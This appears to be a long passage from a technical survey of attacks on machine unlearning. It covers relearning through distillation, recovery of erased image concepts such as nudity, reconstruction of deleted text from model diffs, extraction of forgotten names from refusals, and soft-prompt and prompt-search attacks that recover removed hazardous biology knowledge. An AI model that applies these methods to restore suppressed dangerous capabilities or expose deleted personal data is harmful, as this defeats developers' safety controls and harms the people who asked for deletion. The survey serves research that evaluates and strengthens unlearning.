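Much of this recovery only repairs damage that real erasure would not have caused. The forget sets contained only half the training images from five classes, so a retrained reference would have trained on the other half and would probably classify most of the forgotten cats correctly. An accuracy of 11.7% is far below that level. When the attack had no access to the weights, it left accuracy on the forgotten images below accuracy on the test images in 29 of the 31 combinations of method and collection. Ordinary knowledge of the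 classes could explain those results.

The attack that uses the weights gives stronger evidence of residual knowledge. On CIFAR-100, all eight attacked models classified the forgotten images more accurately (68% to 99%) than the test images (52% to 60%). A model that had never trained on the forgotten images should classify them about as accurately as other new images, so the weights had probably retained information about those particular images. However, the five chosen classes may have been unusually easy, and Sui and colleagues don't report results for a model retrained without the forgotten images, which would settle the question.

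They also ran the steps separately on the pet photographs. With SalUn, the first step alone left accuracy on the forgotten images at 10.8%, slightly below the unlearned model's 12.8%. Adding the second step for the student raised it to 71.2%, and training the unlearned model as well raised it to 94.8%. So the student copied the suppression along with the rest of the unlearned model's behaviour until the attack began selecting and relabelling images. When the attacker had no access to the weights, unlearning methods that did little damage to the rest of the classifier, such as SalUn, were the easiest to attack, because the unlearned model's other labels were more accurate.

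### Expanding a few images through the unlearned generator

*Memory Self-Regeneration* (Polowczyk, Polowczyk et al., 2025) presents MemoRa, an attack that starts from a few pictures of the erased concept and uses the unlearned image generator to make more. MemoRa first adds noise to each picture through a technique called inversion, which uses the unlearned model's own predictions to determine the noise at each step. It stops partway, while the noisy version still contains traces of the picture.

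The attack then finds points between pairs of these noisy versions, following an arc instead of a straight line. The middle of a straight line between two samples of noise has less variation than real noise, which makes the resulting images blurred or distorted. The unlearned model turns the intermediate points into new images. The attack then trains a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of additional weights, on the enlarged collection while keeping the model's existing weights fixed. The training takes about 15 minutes.

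Polowczyk and colleagues measure success as the share of the lost performance that the attack restores:

(after the attack − after erasure) / (original − after erasure)

A score of 100% is a full recovery. These are the scores for versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Erasure method | Church | Parachute | Garbage truck | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 75.0% | 91.7% | 48.2% | 41.5% |
| ESD | 72.1% | 80.9% | 49.0% | 60.2% |
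| SPM | 75.0% | 64.9% | 20.8% | 57.8% |
| SalUn | 62.2% | 84.8% | 51.0% | 7.9% |
| EraseDiff | 51.1% | 52.1% | 17.0% | 7.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 18.0% | 4.1% | 8.0% | 18.4% |
| SH | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

From results like these, Polowczyk and colleagues distinguish short-term forgetting, which a few images quickly reverse, from long-term forgetting, which is harder to reverse. They suggest that in short-term forgetting, which ESD produces, the model retains the visual features but the prompt no longer activates them. In long-term forgetting, the attack has to teach the features again. The type of forgetting depends on both the method and the concept. SalUn's forgetting counts as long-term for nudity, but when SalUn was used to remove parachutes, the attack recovered 85% of them.

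Long-term forgetting also covers very different conditions. EraseDiff and SH had badly damaged the generator. The original model had an FID, a standard measure of distance from real photographs, of 17 (lower is better). The FID was 233 after EraseDiff removed nudity and 129 after SH did. It isn't surprising that a few pictures failed to restore one concept to a generator so damaged.

AdvUnlearn is more interesting because it resisted the attack while its images remained good, with an FID of 19. It trains the model against adversarial prompts, and Polowczyk and colleagues think this overwrites the concept. But they describe AdvUnlearn as changing the text encoder, whereas MemoRa adapts the denoising network. That network might still hold everything the original had learned about parachutes, and the attack may have worked poorly only because the changed encoder garbled the prompt.

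To show that MemoRa restores knowledge instead of supplying it, Polowczyk and colleagues trained it on nude images of one sex and tested it on the other. In a model unlearned with ESD, training on images of men brought detections of female nudity back to about the original model's level. This test is useful because the attacker's images contained no female nudity. But a model that had never been trained on nudity might generalise in the same way, since it would still have learned how men and women differ.

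Only a comparison with a reference model retrained without the target could rule that out. *UNO* (2025) made this comparison for other image generators, giving each unlearned model and a retrained reference 20 examples of the target and 50 training steps. Every unlearned model then produced the target less often than the reference did when the target was a handwritten digit, and more often when it was a celebrity's face. These were single runs, but the digit results show that a model can recover a concept from a few images without retaining any advantage over a model that never learned it.

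### Distilling into a fresh model

If ordinary distillation copies the suppression, a defender can use it to complete the unlearning. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained small models from scratch so that they could also train exact reference models. Their 100-million-parameter language model learned from about a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and the task was to remove the Korean. Their 300-million-parameter arithmetic model learned all four operations, and the task was to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. They trained the reference models without the Korean or without multiplication and division.

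Lee and colleagues began with the best teacher available, the reference model. They distilled it into two students, one starting from the original model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students matched the reference's output probabilities almost exactly, even on the material to be forgotten. The researchers then trained all three models on that material for 500 steps, trying ten learning rates and taking the attacker's best result at each point. The student that started from random weights relearned the material about as slowly as the reference, while the one that started from the original weights relearned it much faster.

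This is probably the clearest evidence that a model can match the reference's outputs without the skill being erased. Both students would pass a test comparing their behaviour with the reference's, but one student's weights still made the removed skill easy to relearn.

A developer who needs unlearning has no such reference to copy, so the next experiment used unlearned models as teachers. Lee and colleagues made them in three ways: gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set, training the model to give every token equal probability (MaxEnt), and representation misdirection (RMU). On arithmetic, MaxEnt cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1.3%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 87.5% to about 80%.

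The researchers distilled each teacher into a student with random weights, using unlabelled training text. Every student relearned more slowly than its teacher, and some were close to the reference in speed. RMU gave the weakest result on arithmetic. Its arithmetic teacher was also poor, with 62% accuracy on the skills to keep and 6.8% on those to remove.

Training a student from random weights costs roughly as much as training a new model. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model instead of starting afresh:

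damaged weights = (1 − α) · unlearned weights + α · β · random noise

They then distil the undamaged version into the damaged one until it regains at least 95% of its performance on the retained skills. A larger α slows relearning, but the repair takes more compute. An α of 0.2 helped noticeably on Korean, but arithmetic needed at least 0.55.

At its strongest, UNDO resisted relearning as well as the reference model retrained on filtered data, using 60–80% as much compute. That saving is modest, and the figure counts only training steps, leaving out the compute needed to run the teacher. The larger benefit is that the developer has to label only about 0.01% of the training data, whereas retraining on filtered data requires finding every Korean document.

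The evidence is weaker for a realistic target. Lee and colleagues tested UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, using the hazardous-knowledge questions of the WMDP benchmark. UNDO slowed relearning compared with MaxEnt or RMU alone, but it also lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 4.88 percentage points, and other robust methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers blame insufficient distillation, which used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training.

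### Copying ignorance from a filtered model

In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a teacher that had never learned the target knowledge. The teacher was Deep Ignorance, a language model whose developers filtered hazardous biology out of its training data, and the student was Zephyr-7B, which had that knowledge. They used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token, so training corrects what the student would actually write.

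They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics and checked whether the biology knowledge returned. The table shows the models' accuracy on a fill-in version of the WMDP biology questions.

| Model | Before maths training | After maths training | Average on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Ignorance (the teacher) | 24.63% | 25.19% | 42.19% |
| Zephyr-7B unlearned with RMU | 28.07% | 36.25% | 56.94% |
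| Zephyr-7B after distillation | 31.32% | 31.97% | 51.43% |

The distilled Zephyr model knew slightly more biology than the RMU model at first, but training it on unrelated mathematics brought hardly any back. The model may still have retained the knowledge, because it started from weights that contained it. The student in Lee and colleagues' experiment started from similar weights and relearned quickly when trained directly on the forgotten material.

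A similar experiment by Shang and colleagues suggests how the biology result might hold up under a harder test. They distilled a model trained from the start to be safe into an ordinary one, then fine-tuned the distilled model on mathematics mixed with harmful examples. It stayed safer than a conventionally safety-trained model when up to 10% of the examples were harmful. At 20% it was no longer safer, although the model trained for safety from the start remained much safer than both. If the biology result follows the same pattern, distillation suppresses the knowledge more durably but doesn't remove it.

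### How much the outputs can carry

Self-distillation seems to pass on only what someone can first elicit in the model's outputs, which would explain most of these results. Plain distillation of the unlearned pet classifier recovered almost nothing, and fresh students of unlearned language models inherited little that helped them relearn. In *DUET* (2026), a student distilled from a model that gradient ascent had severely damaged also inherited the general damage.

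Work on subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a trait from a teacher's outputs on unrelated subjects, complicates this explanation. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (*Beyond Owls*, 2026) trained a language model to count letters, had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions, and filtered out anything about counting letters or spelling. They then trained a student, a new copy of the base model, on the answers. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control trained on the base model's own answers scored 26.6%. When they trained only the attention layers of both teacher and student, the student reached 59.8%.

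In a harder task, the teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher. A student trained on the text alone explained none. The teacher's probabilities must therefore contain information about the task in patterns too faint for a reader to notice.

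The student in these experiments shared the teacher's base model, and it is unclear how much that matters. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which transfer strictly required shared starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that preferences could pass between language models with different starting weights, training data and even architectures. If the second finding extends to capabilities, starting the student from random weights would not guarantee that nothing leaks, and a developer who distils an unlearned model would still need to test the student.

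But the teachers in these studies had active traits, and an unlearned teacher is supposed to have a suppressed one. Whether a suppressed capability passes to students in the same way is an open question. Lee and colleagues trained their students on the unlearned teachers' full probabilities, which gave them ample opportunity to pick up such a capability, yet the best of them relearned about as slowly as the reference.

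### Distilling a prompted or steered model

An attacker could also find a prompt that makes the unlearned model reveal the unlearned knowledge, then train the model to give the same answers without the prompt. For example, an attacker could use the Who Is Harry Potter model's answers to questions in Russian to train it to answer the same questions in English. Instead of a prompt, the attacker could use activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the model's hidden states as it runs.

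Each part of this already works for other purposes. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) trains the effect of a safety prompt into a model's weights. Dubiński and colleagues steered a model into cheating at a computer chess game, then trained unsteered copies only on number sequences the steered model had produced. The copies tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the base model.

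Unlearning researchers have used this method to remove knowledge. *DUET* distils a teacher whose prompt makes it behave as if it had forgotten, and *CUSE* (2026) does something similar for models that handle both images and text. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) uses two auxiliary models to change a third model's probabilities as it runs, then distils the combined system into one model. No 2026 paper appears to distil a prompted or steered language model back into itself to undo unlearning.

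Training a model on its own recovered answers would make the recovery permanent and convenient, but most of the evidence for residual knowledge would come from the prompt or steering that first produced those answers. The training would add evidence only if it also brought back facts that the prompt or steering had not.

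## Information revealed by the removal itself

Attacks such as Concept Score Relearning use the original model to supply the missing capability. Someone who has both the original and the unlearned model can also compare them to find out what the developer removed. This mainly threatens privacy, because the original model may have memorised details about thousands of people, and the comparison can identify the few who asked for deletion.

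### Reversed model guidance

In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, later retitled *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) apply guidance to a language model's versions from before and after unlearning. They assume that training on the forget set had moved the earlier model part of the way from the later model's predictions towards the forgotten text:

p_before ∝ p_after^(1−λ) · q^λ

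Here q is the probability of each next token in the forgotten text, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the training went. Solving for q gives

log q = log p_after + w · (log p_before − log p_after), with w = 1/λ

up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With w above 1, the attack continues past the earlier model in the same direction.

Suppose only two words could come next. The earlier model gives the true word a probability of 0.4 and the alternative 0.6, and the later model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Both models rank the alternative higher. With w = 2, the formula squares each earlier probability and divides it by the later one, which gives 0.4²/0.1 = 1.6 for the true word and 0.6²/0.9 = 0.4 for the alternative. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.8 and 0.2, so the attacker picks the true word.

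The division can also give an absurd word a high score if the later model gives it a tiny probability. Wu and colleagues therefore consider only words whose probability under the earlier model is at least 1/100,000 of the most likely word's.

They fine-tuned two pretrained models, Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B, on several collections of text. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the same pretrained models with a random tenth of the text left out. These later models were therefore true retrained references, but only with respect to the fine-tuning data. The attacker knew the first half of each forgotten passage, or the question for TOFU, and had to produce the rest. The table shows how often the attack reproduced the rest exactly.

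| Text | Model | Later model alone | Earlier model alone | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| BBC news | Llama-2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU | Llama-2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| General biology | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| General biology | Llama-2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

On invented medical records, the rate rose from 14% with the earlier model alone to 21% with both models. The earlier model alone is the fair baseline, because anyone who has both models could use it by itself. Against that baseline, the attack's effect ranges from a small increase in the leak to doubling it. The gain shrank as the earlier model memorised its training text more thoroughly. The best w varied with the model and the amount of training, and a real attacker would have to guess it.

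The later models in this experiment had never trained on the forgotten passages, so they are what perfect unlearning of the fine-tuning data would produce. They still helped the attacker. Formal definitions of unlearning compare the unlearned model with the retrained reference, so they give no guarantee against an attacker who also has the earlier model. The leak comes from having both models, so a successful attack is not evidence of residual knowledge in the unlearned model. In the two-word example, the later model's 0.1 is only the probability the true word would have without the forgotten text.

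Imperfect unlearning can weaken this attack. On TOFU with Phi-1.5, Wu and colleagues tested six variants of gradient ascent and Negative Preference Optimization, and the attack succeeded between 7.3% and 9.0% of the time, compared with 12.0% for exact unlearning. It succeeded least against the methods that damaged the model most, presumably because the damage obscured the difference the attack relies on. However, they used a smaller w for these tests, which may explain some of the gap.

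### Reconstructing text from the change in weights

*TRACE* (2026) describes an attack that needs the models from before and after unlearning, but none of the forgotten text. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. Unlearning a passage typically changes only the embeddings of the tokens in it, so comparing the two models' embeddings gives the attacker a short list of tokens. The attack builds sequences from these tokens, one token at a time, keeping those to which the earlier model assigns a high probability and the later model a low one.

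The experiments removed eight TOFU examples at a time from Llama-2-7B, using six approximate unlearning methods. The attack reproduced 90% to 96% of the examples exactly, but only 8% to 29% when it ranked sequences by the earlier model's predictions alone. With 128 examples removed at once, the success rate was above 70%. An attacker who sees only output probabilities has to search the whole vocabulary. In a test on news articles with a smaller model, this cut the success rate from 76% to 55%.

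Exact retraining greatly reduced the success of this attack, although the attack still recovered a few examples. Wu and colleagues found the opposite with reversed guidance, probably because their attack needs the model to make sound predictions after unlearning, which retraining ensures. This attack instead relies on weight changes specific to the forgotten text. Gradient ascent produces such changes, while retraining changes weights throughout the model and hides the list of tokens.

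Image models leak information in similar ways. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that attackers reconstruct forgotten images better from the difference between the model's versions before and after unlearning than from the original model alone. *WARP* (2025) describes an attack that removes the part of the weight change due to retained data, then reconstructs the forgotten sample from the rest.

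### Contrastive decoding diffing

The same arithmetic can reveal what a developer added to a model. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) compare a fine-tuned model with its base model and generate text using

log p = (1 + β) · log p_tuned − β · log p_base

This is the formula for reversed guidance with w = 1 + β. The fine-tuned model takes the place of the earlier model because it has seen the text, and the base model takes the place of the later one. The default β = 1 gives w = 2, as in the two-word example.

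The method, called contrastive decoding diffing, starts from an empty string or a word such as "The" or "In", without the formatting that marks a conversation. With so little context, the base model gives no continuation a high probability, so the fine-tuning has more influence on the text.

Brzozowski and colleagues tested 20 fine-tuned models, made by teaching five sets of false facts to four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. A grading model scored the recovered information from 1 to 5, with a 4 requiring at least two specific names, numbers or mechanisms. The method averaged 4 or more on 16 of the 20 models. An earlier method, which compares hidden states and needs access to the weights, averaged 2.42 overall. Without the contrast with the base model, the largest model's average score fell from 3.49 to 1.82. The smallest Gemma model still scored 3.71 without the contrast, compared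 with 4.31 with it.

The method also recovered an unintended detail of the training data. The language model that wrote the training documents had put an invented expert, Dr Elena Rodriguez, into all five sets. She appeared in 49% of the text recovered from models trained on false facts about baking, but in only 0.5% of the documents those models were trained on. How often something appears in the recovered text is therefore a poor guide to how often it appeared in the training data.

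The attacker needs the full set of next-token scores from both models, so the method fails if a provider shows only the top few probabilities or none. These fine-tuned models had also learned from many documents about a handful of facts. One person's record in a large, varied collection would be much harder to find this way.

In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) run a base model and its fine-tuned version on unrelated web text and count which tokens the fine-tuning made more likely. A model fine-tuned on documents about cakes assigns higher probability to "cake" and "culinary" even in text about something else. This effect persisted when the training data contained twice as much ordinary text as text on the topic. They did not test unlearned models, but counting the tokens that became less likely after unlearning might reveal the removed topic in the same way.

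### Naming the erased concepts in an image generator

Most recovery attacks on image generators start from the name of the erased concept, which the developer may not have disclosed. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds the name by comparing the public original model's weights with the unlearned model's.

Let ΔW be the change in one weight matrix, and let x be the vector that a candidate word, such as "church", sends into that matrix. The size of the change in the layer's response to the word is

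‖ΔW·x‖² = xᵀ(ΔWᵀΔW)x

An editing method such as Unified Concept Editing is designed so that the weight change ΔW alters a layer's output a lot for erased concepts and very little for preserved ones. Deng and colleagues combine the matrices ΔWᵀΔW from layers that receive the same kind of input, and measure how much of the total change each candidate concept accounts for. They first downweight the directions that most words share, which would otherwise give many candidates high scores. After choosing the best candidate, they repeatedly look for the one that explains most of the remaining change, and stop when the leading candidate no longer stands out from the rest. The number of candidates chosen by then gives the number of erased concepts.

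A result counted as correct only if it listed every erased object and no others. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the attack was correct for every model in nearly all settings, even when Unified Concept Editing had erased 20 objects. Its lowest score on that generator was 94%, for ESD with five objects erased. An attacker could instead generate images of every candidate with both models and see which ones got worse. For the same kind of ESD model, this found only 16.2% of the erased objects, even when the attacker knew how many there were, while the weight comparison found them all and takes seconds. The image comparison does poorly because erasing one object also damages others.

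These tests were fairly favourable to the attack because the candidate list was normally 1,000 object names that included all the right answers, and the unlearned models differed from the original only by the erasure. Deng and colleagues give the example of a company that erases particular people to protect their privacy, but they did not test faces because the erasure methods they tried on faces also damaged other content.

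The attack identifies the inputs that an edit affected. It would work equally well if the edit had destroyed every trace of the concept, so its accuracy doesn't measure residual knowledge.

### Finding forgotten questions from refusals

Language models can reveal the target without any comparison. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, use only an unlearned model's text output and questions that the developer did not ask it to forget. They split these questions into a list of people or companies and a list of templates, such as "Where was … born?". They then combine names and templates and look for unusual refusals.

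Trying every combination of name and template would take too long, so the attack keeps a running estimate of how suspicious each name is and how informative each template is. A refusal makes the name more suspicious, while a template that draws refusals for every name is given less weight. The attack uses most of its questions on promising combinations. Because unlearning one fact often makes a model refuse questions about related ones, the attack ends by asking the same number of questions about each leading name.

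Au and colleagues tested the attack on three language models, three unlearning methods and three datasets, with one forgotten name (or pair of names) in each dataset. The attack identified the forgotten name or pair every time. On TOFU it used 5,000 questions out of about 804,000 possible combinations, and a version that stopped early needed about half as many. It then reconstructed 87% of the forgotten TOFU questions, and about 58% of the questions it proposed were correct. A proposed question counted as correct if it concerned the same person and topic, even if it was about a different fact.

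Models that scored well on ordinary unlearning tests were still vulnerable to the attack. On a dataset about pairs of invented companies, models unlearned with Negative Preference Optimization produced none of the wording of the forgotten answers, but the attack reconstructed 96% of the questions. The question itself can be sensitive. If a clinical assistant answers most questions about a patient but refuses one about HIV treatment, the refusal reveals the association that the developer wanted to hide.

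The attack as tested needs the forgotten name to appear in the retained questions too, so it would miss someone if the developer removed all of their records. When the model had forgotten two TOFU authors, the attack still ranked both above everyone else, but it got the number of forgotten authors wrong in 7 of 18 runs.

Both attacks can reveal a target's name to an attacker who didn't know it. An attacker who learns that the erased concept was "church" can then use reverse-guided fine-tuning or Concept Score Relearning. One who learns which author a language model refuses to discuss can then ask about that author in another language. Only this second step could provide evidence of residual knowledge.

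### Publishing successive versions of open weights

Developers now routinely release refined versions of earlier models, and anyone who publishes an unlearned version of an open model should assume that attackers have kept the original. Mixing the removal with other updates helps little. When Wu and colleagues added up to ten times as much unrelated training data as they had removed, their attack became only slightly weaker. Adding enough noise to the training to remove most of the attack's advantage also ruined the model. In *TRACE*, further fine-tuning weakened the attack somewhat, while compressing the unlearned model to 4-bit weights made almost no difference.

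There is also a conflict between proving a deletion and hiding it. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) proposes that a provider show users how much less likely their data has become since unlearning. Reversed guidance exploits the same drop in probability. The paper's solution is to widen this gap between the original and unlearned models where necessary, then keep the original in service and reject any draft answer for which the gap is large. This may suit a company that keeps its models on its own servers, but the original still contains the data. The filter offers no protection for open weights, because users can run the original without it.

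The safer course is to remove personal data before the first release and to guard old internal versions of the model as carefully as the data itself. Companies that offer models only through an online service can also withhold token probabilities. This blocks contrastive decoding, but attackers can still search for refusals.

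## Soft prompts and other optimised inputs

Someone who knows what a developer removed can try to recover it without changing the unlearned model's weights, by searching for an input that makes the model produce it. The most powerful searches look for vectors, which are lists of numbers, instead of words. Anyone who runs a language model on their own computer can bypass its token embeddings and feed any vectors directly to the first layer, including ones that match no token. A soft prompt is a few such vectors found by optimisation.

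### How to find a soft prompt

The attacker writes the question as usual, adds one or more vectors after it, and picks a target, which is the text the model should write next. The model computes the probability of the target given the question and the vectors. The attacker then uses the same calculation as in training, the gradient, to find out how to shift each number in the vectors to make the target more likely. In training, the gradient would change the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and only the vectors change. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, repeated the update

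e ← e − s · sign(∇L), with L = −log P(target | question, e)

where e is the soft prompt and s is a small step size. The sign function moves every number by the same amount, and this was the most stable of the five optimisation methods they tried.

The target can be the complete answer, which the attacker must then already know, or just an opening such as "Sure, the answer is", which leaves the model to supply the rest.

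The attacker can fit separate vectors to each question, or fit one universal prompt to many questions by minimising the average loss across them. An auditor can then test the universal prompt on questions whose answers were not used to fit it.

### A hundred attempts at each question

Schwinn and colleagues attacked the Who Is Harry Potter model with 55 short questions that GPT-4 had written about the novels. They counted an answer as correct if it contained a keyword. The original model answered 19 questions correctly (34.5%) and the unlearned model answered 2 (3.6%). When asked to name Harry's godfather, the unlearned model began describing a character in a different novel, but with a soft prompt it named Sirius Black.

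The targets were openings that did not reveal the answers. The researchers let the model write a continuation after each of 100 optimisation steps and counted a question as answered if any continuation contained the keyword. In some tests they also decoded text from the model's earlier layers, which gave them more chances per question. The table shows the best results for a universal prompt, each obtained with a single vector.

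| Model and method | Attempts per question | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, plain question | 1 | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, plain question | 1 | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, random sampling | 100 | 27.8% |
| Soft prompt, final layer only | 100 | 25.5% |
| Soft prompt, all layers | 100 from each layer | 30.9% |
| Soft prompt combined with sampling | Many | 38.2% |

The last figure is higher than the original model's score, but this doesn't mean that the attack recovered everything the original knew. The original had one attempt per question. If a model has a probability p of answering correctly on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one correct answer in m attempts is

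1 − (1 − p)^m

With p = 3.6% and m = 100, this is about 97%. Random sampling from the unlearned model succeeded on an average of 3.6% of attempts, but its cumulative score was only 27.8% because its successes were concentrated on some of the questions. Schwinn and colleagues don't report the original model's score with the same number of attempts, which would be the fair comparison.

Sampling also did slightly better than the soft prompt when both used only the final layer. This method requires no optimisation, only asking the same question repeatedly and drawing each token from the model's ten most likely. The soft prompt did better on individual attempts, with 9.7% of continuations correct when it triggered the opening. Some of this gain may come from the opening itself, since the model continued from it and a user could simply type it in.

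Adding more vectors made the attack worse. The universal prompt's final-layer score fell from 25.5% with one vector to 16.4% with 20. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the vectors become very good at producing the opening without necessarily helping the model find the answer.

### Forcing answers that the model never learned

Chen and colleagues raise the main objection to this kind of test. They fitted soft prompts to the complete TOFU answers and counted how many vectors it took to produce each one. A model that retains an answer should require fewer vectors than one that doesn't. They started with a few vectors, gave the optimiser up to 3,000 steps, and doubled the number of vectors whenever it failed.

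All the models needed about the same number of soft-prompt vectors to produce an answer. Llama-2-7B needed an average of 2.95 after it had learned the fictitious authors, and between 3.06 and 3.40 after unlearning with one of seven methods. The plain Llama-2-7B, which had never trained on TOFU, needed 3.07, so the similar figures before and after unlearning don't show that the methods failed. The results for Llama-3-8B were similar, and no difference between any two versions was statistically significant. With 10,000 optimisation steps, one or two vectors were enough for every answer.

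The number of vectors varied so much between questions that the test could easily have missed a small difference. Even so, if a model that was never trained on an invented author can be made to output the author's biography, getting the same output from an unlearned model is no evidence that it retains the biography.

Chen and colleagues then removed the question and used strings of random characters as targets. No model could have memorised these strings, and the beginning of one doesn't help predict the rest. A single vector could make the model write 150 random characters, which is longer than any text in TOFU, and ten vectors could make it write more than 400. Some runs had to be restarted, but no string needed more than ten restarts.

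A rough calculation shows why this is possible. Each character came from a set of 94, so it carries log₂ 94 ≈ 6.55 bits, and 150 characters carry about 983 bits. A vector for either model has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, so it can hold 65,536 bits, and the string needs only 1.5% of that. The optimiser can therefore encode the whole answer in the vector, and the model only has to decode it.

A real answer needs much less space than a random string because the model already assigns some sentences a higher probability than others. If it gives the correct answer a probability of one in a billion, about 30 bits are enough to single that answer out. Chen and colleagues compare the attack to prompt tuning, which trains a soft prompt on many examples and is an established alternative to fine-tuning. The attack trains a soft prompt on one example, so it is a form of training on the answer.

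This attack is also of little use to an outsider, who would need to know both the forgotten question and its answer. Au and colleagues point out that recovery attacks generally assume the attacker already knows the question.

### Held-out facts

The objection is much weaker against the attack by Schwinn and colleagues, because their targets didn't contain the answers. They used the correct answer only at the end, to check whether any attempt had produced it. Picking one of 100 attempts adds at most log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of information. That might be enough to guess a common first name, but a model that had never encountered the novels would be very unlikely to name Hagrid's giant spider, Aragog, in 100 attempts.

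Even an attack that fits its vectors to complete answers can provide evidence of residual knowledge if the auditor withholds some of the forget set from it. A universal prompt can store only the answers it was fitted to. If it also recovers the held-out facts, they must have come from the model, unless they can be guessed or inferred from the facts used for fitting.

Schwinn and colleagues tried this with the Harry Potter questions. A soft prompt fitted to a quarter of the questions recovered answers to 28.6% of the rest, or 23.8% using only the final layer. This is good evidence that the model still held some of the knowledge, but sampling without a soft prompt had already recovered answers to 27.8% of the full set, so the soft prompt added little evidence.

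In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) ran a stricter version. They edited three language models to associate certain athletes with the wrong sport, then trained soft prompts to produce the correct sports for half of those athletes and tested the prompts on the other half. The athletes played baseball, basketball or American football, so a prompt that always produced the same sport would be right only about a third of the time.

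The attack recovered little. In most tests, accuracy on the held-out athletes was close to guessing or about the same for every editing method. The exception was Gemma-2-9B, where accuracy exceeded 60% for edits restricted to the parts of the model with the greatest direct effect on its output. It stayed below 40% for edits to the whole model and for edits to the layers that first retrieve an athlete's sport. Unlike Chen and colleagues' version, this soft prompt could therefore distinguish edits that left the knowledge in place from edits that were harder to undo.

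This design needs facts that are independent of one another. If a developer removes a model's knowledge of which sport each basketball player plays, a soft prompt trained on half of the players could make the model answer "basketball" every time, which would also be correct for the other half. Guo and colleagues make this point about retraining the weights, but it applies equally to soft prompts.

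A failed attack also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Some of these prompts were fitted to only eight athletes, which may have been too few to find a general way of retrieving the answers. In another test by Guo and colleagues, where the target was every basketball player, one edited model never gave the correct sport when completing a sentence, but chose it 76.7% of the time when the question listed four options and included worked examples. Finding this took no optimisation, but an auditor who relied on sentence completion would have missed it.

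### Searching over real words

Restricting an attack to real words also limits how much information it can supply. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each token in a prompt can carry at most 15 bits, compared with 65,536 for a vector. A prompt would need at least 66 tokens to carry the 983 bits of the random string, and in practice probably far more. Chen and colleagues suggest that word-level searches might therefore suit audits better. However, these searches are slow, and researchers often use them to force only the first few words of an answer.

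*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to rewrite the question and another to score each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the forgotten answer it reveals. The attack keeps the best prompts and rewrites them, for up to five rounds and 4,220 prompts per question. The table shows the share of 400 forgotten TOFU questions for which a small Llama model revealed the answer. SimNPO is a simplified form of Negative Preference Optimization (NPO).

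| Unlearning method | Plain question | 1,000 samples without refinement | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 2.00% | 45.25% | 60.00% |
| NPO | 4.75% | 18.75% | 36.25% |
| Preference training towards "I don't know" | 0.00% | 4.75% | 22.00% |
| Representation misdirection (RMU) | 0.25% | 1.75% | 16.50% |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 0.00% | 1.75% | 8.25% |

Rybak and colleagues argue that if a model has truly forgotten something, no prompt should reliably recover it. But in their attack, the model that rewrites the questions sees the correct answer, which weakens this argument. It is told not to reveal the answer, but it doesn't always comply. For example, one question asks where a fictitious author grew up, and the rewritten versions mention her upbringing in Karachi, which is the correct answer.

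Another successful prompt contains a subtler hint. It asks which region would be the setting for a fictional world inspired by the novels of Rajeev Majumdar, and the model answers that it would be a South Asian country. A model that had never seen TOFU might well guess this from the name. Rybak and colleagues did not run the attack on such a model, so it is hard to tell how much of the 60% is residual knowledge. The differences between unlearning methods are more informative, because the rewriting model had the same advantage against all of them.

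Their results on the WMDP biology questions are even weaker evidence. One method reached a 93% success rate, but each question has only four options, and the search stops as soon as the correct letter becomes the most likely. The rewriting model also sees the probability of every option and can change the question. In one published example, the new question is about a different property. Enough rewriting might make any chosen letter the most likely, even for a model that lacks the relevant knowledge.

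A simpler attack adds almost no information. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, start by finding the words that matter most in a question. They remove one token at a time and measure how much the probability of the answer falls:

contribution of a token = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | question without the token)

For longer answers, they average the log probability over the answer's tokens. They do this with the original model, then ask the unlearned model the same question with a short instruction at the end, such as "Your answer should focus on How, Northern." They try different subsets of the important words and always take the model's most likely reply.

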